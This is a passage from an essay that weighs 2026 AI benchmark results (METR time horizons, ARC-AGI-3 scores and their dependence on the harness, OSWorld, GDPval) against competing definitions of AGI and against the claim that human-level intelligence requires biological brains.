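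The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, but mathematicians also prove things that nobody knew before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. This long-standing conjecture states that if a network of points and lines can't be split apart by removing any one line, it has a collection of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. The claim is OpenAI's own, but the company published the proof, so mathematicians can check it.

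METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can handle. It records how long skilled people take over each task, most of them in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form to the system's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days.

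A system that fails half the time is of limited use as a colleague. If β were 1, a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and statistics. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later, correcting a statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that such choices matter more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, so the result for Mythos Preview is a rough lower limit.

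### Learning unfamiliar games

A system could do well in mathematics or programming because it has read so much about them. The foundation ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns something new. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 small puzzle environments, which the foundation tested on 458 people. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers also left out the cultural knowledge that language models usually rely on.

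That May 2026 analysis found that a model could finish a level without learning the game, and then fail to use its success to choose better actions. GPT-6 Astra did much better four months later. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested.

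Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, so keeping a record of earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking harder at each step.

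Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize uses one standard setup for its official scores to keep comparisons fair. But a harness is software running on silicon, so the higher score is equally good evidence about whether the task needs neurons, unless the harness contained people's solutions to the games. TNW reports that the Provider Adapter uses documented features available to any developer.

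ARC Prize's *Results* includes several newer models. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier tests in the series, require finding the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids and involve no exploration.

| Model and date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2, 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
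| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Meta Muse Spark Open, 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

ARC Prize does not list a harness beside each of these scores. Its 99.95% entry for GPT-6 Astra matches the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores are not comparable with the 62.7%. The lower rows show that a model's score on one test can be a poor predictor of its score on another. DeepSeek's model solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 and almost none of ARC-AGI-3, although a difference in harness might explain part of the gap.

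ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, but this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that ARC Prize kept an environment if at least two of ten people solved it, then set the human standard at the median number of actions among those who succeeded, so people who failed do not lower the standard. The objection is fair, and it makes Astra's efficiency more impressive, because Astra was compared with people who had solved the game. ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. At least two people solved each task, but the average person reportedly scored about 60%, a figure that the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* could not trace to a particular set of tasks.

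### Ordinary work

AI systems do less well on tasks that resemble a day's work. OSWorld 2.0 tests them on long computer tasks, which they carry out by using programs as a person would. When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best system fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out weeks after the benchmark. OpenAI's figures come from simulations of how long each task would take and may give credit for partly finished work, so they do not show that the rate of full completion more than tripled between June and September.

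Research is harder to score, because much of the skill is in judging which results are worth having. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These cases show that a system can have the technical skill for a project and still fall short in the judgement it requires. They don't establish a general success rate, because there are only two of them and newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.8.

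GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, shows a similar contrast between its perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and its reported performance on other tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in loops. The model also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of programming ability. An OpenAI employee suggested that last-minute changes to the model might explain why early testers had been more positive. Users' complaints are weak evidence of how often a system fails, but the perfect score on puzzle games plainly did not guarantee that the model would work well on other tasks.

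One measure of reliability is whether a system gets the same question right every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result on a test that uses real spreadsheets and financial documents. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and each attempt independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), and an accountant with that accuracy would still need someone to check the work. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the system probably answered some correctly every time and others hardly ever.

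### Whether this is human-level

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. ARC Prize says that a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In an October 2026 article, EconoTimes notes that Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show whether it meets OpenAI's definition, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on a new version of that test, but this gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

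The Forecasting Research Institute set a far more demanding standard in a 2026 survey, requiring a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected a system to meet it in 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. No human could meet this standard, because nobody is a better lawyer, translator and chemist than 90% of the people in each job. Chalmers's comparison with an average human is closer to the ordinary meaning of human-level intelligence, and a system could reach that level decades before it met the institute's standard.

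Even by the lower standard, existing systems are hard to place because their abilities are so uneven. Astra does mathematics that almost nobody can do, so its average across many tasks might be far above a person's while it still fails at things most office workers can do. Human-level intelligence requires the whole range of abilities, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a missing skill. TNW reports that Astra also improved unevenly on the previous model, inventing false answers less often on one knowledge test but doing worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

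Learning after training may be the largest gap. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can remember the correction for years. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so it can keep what it learns about a new game only in its notes or in the reasoning that the harness preserves. Software can save those notes for later, but consulting notes is different from improving with practice. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system carries what it learned from one level to the next, not whether it can learn a profession over several years. Developers can retrain a model on new material, but it may then forget old skills, the weakness Hiesinger described.

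According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence was still lacking. *Expansión* reported in September 2026 that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun goes further, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy.

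The developers have a commercial interest in favorable results, so their figures need checking. According to TNW, a comparison by Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI attributed most variation of this kind to ordinary noise between test runs. The ARC-AGI-3 results are stronger evidence because ARC Prize ran the test itself.

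Sceptics also have to update their predictions as results change. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on ARC-AGI-3, says that solving the test would not prove a system is AGI, but that people could be very confident there was no AGI while the test remained unsolved. That confidence was reasonable in early 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. By November the test no longer supported it, so sceptics who deny that these systems are human-level now need other evidence, such as the systems' unreliability at long tasks.

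LeCun and Marcus object to today's language models and to claims made for them. LeCun wants engineers to build systems that learn how the physical world works, and Marcus has long favoured combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Both kinds of system could run on ordinary computers. If either man is right, these models will fall short of human-level intelligence, but for reasons unrelated to biological neurons.

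### What a success or a failure proves

To show that a task does not require biological neurons, an AI system must do the task itself, without having seen the answers in advance or relying on a person for the difficult part. ARC Prize reduces the risk that systems have already seen the answers by reporting its main scores on environments it does not publish. Human help is a greater risk in research, where a person may choose the question, correct the agent's course and discard its failures.

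A list of such successes does not establish that one machine could have all of human intelligence. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- For every task t, there is a machine m that can do t.
- There is a machine m that can do every task t.

Calculators and chess programs are evidence that individual abilities don't require a brain, but combining many abilities in one mind might still require one. GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that it doesn't, because the same model proves theorems, learns games and operates a computer, though not all equally well. Someone who still thinks biology is necessary can point to the tasks AI systems still can't do, but would need to explain why those tasks require living tissue when so many similar ones don't.

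A failure is much harder to interpret. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games. The problem was that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reports that when its researchers preserved the reasoning and condensed old material instead of cutting it off, the model tripled its overall score and solved all six levels of that game with the same weights. An observer might have blamed the original failure on the lack of a body, or of anything like a living animal's curiosity, but the model improved without the addition of anything biological.

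AI systems can fail for many reasons, including too little training, misreading a screen, or an unclear question. Failures would be evidence that human-level intelligence requires biology if machines of very different designs kept failing at the same ability and researchers traced that ability to a process found only in living tissue. None of the failures at spreadsheets, office software or research comes close to meeting the second condition.

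### Learning from human writing

Language models acquire their abilities by learning from text that people wrote. Someone who believes human-level intelligence requires a biological brain can therefore object that those abilities still depended on neurons.

The fact that AI systems learned their skills from human work does not show that thinking requires living material, because the origin of a skill does not change what is performing it now. A student who learned algebra from a textbook still does the algebra herself. People also get most of their knowledge from others. Children are taught the decimal system, and a mathematician who proves a new theorem relies on centuries of other people's work.

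The objection would be stronger if the models only repeated what they had read. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded in January that the leading systems could still reason only about subjects covered in their training. Later results make that conclusion harder to defend. Nobody had written down solutions to the unpublished games, and a model could not have copied a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture if none existed. Developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, but people also learn by practising on similar problems.

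Training on human writing weakens the test much more for claims about innate organisation. Zador thinks that only a machine built like a brain could match human abilities. The success of transformers, whose design owes little to the brain, is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. If people's innate organisation affects which distinctions they draw, what they notice and how they divide up a problem, it leaves traces throughout their writing, and a network that learns to predict this writing could acquire some of the same organisation. Engineers do something similar on purpose when they train a small network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A model might therefore depend on a structure that evolution first produced in brains, even though nobody built it into the model.

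The text also limits what language models can show about compact rules. As with a brain, the description of a trained model can be no longer than its ingredients allow:

K(model) ≤ training code + text + chance + a small constant

Language models show that training code, which can be short, and an enormous amount of human writing can together produce a wide range of abilities. The human genome holds far less information than that writing does. A trillion words, at about six bytes each, take up 6 terabytes, nearly 8,000 times the genome's capacity.

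A stricter test would withhold human writing from the machine. DeepMind did this for board games with AlphaZero, which received only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, with no human games to learn from. It trained by playing against itself and became stronger than the best earlier programs. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate its own experience and score it. Nobody has used self-play alone to produce a system that can also write a contract, teach a class or decide which scientific question to ask.
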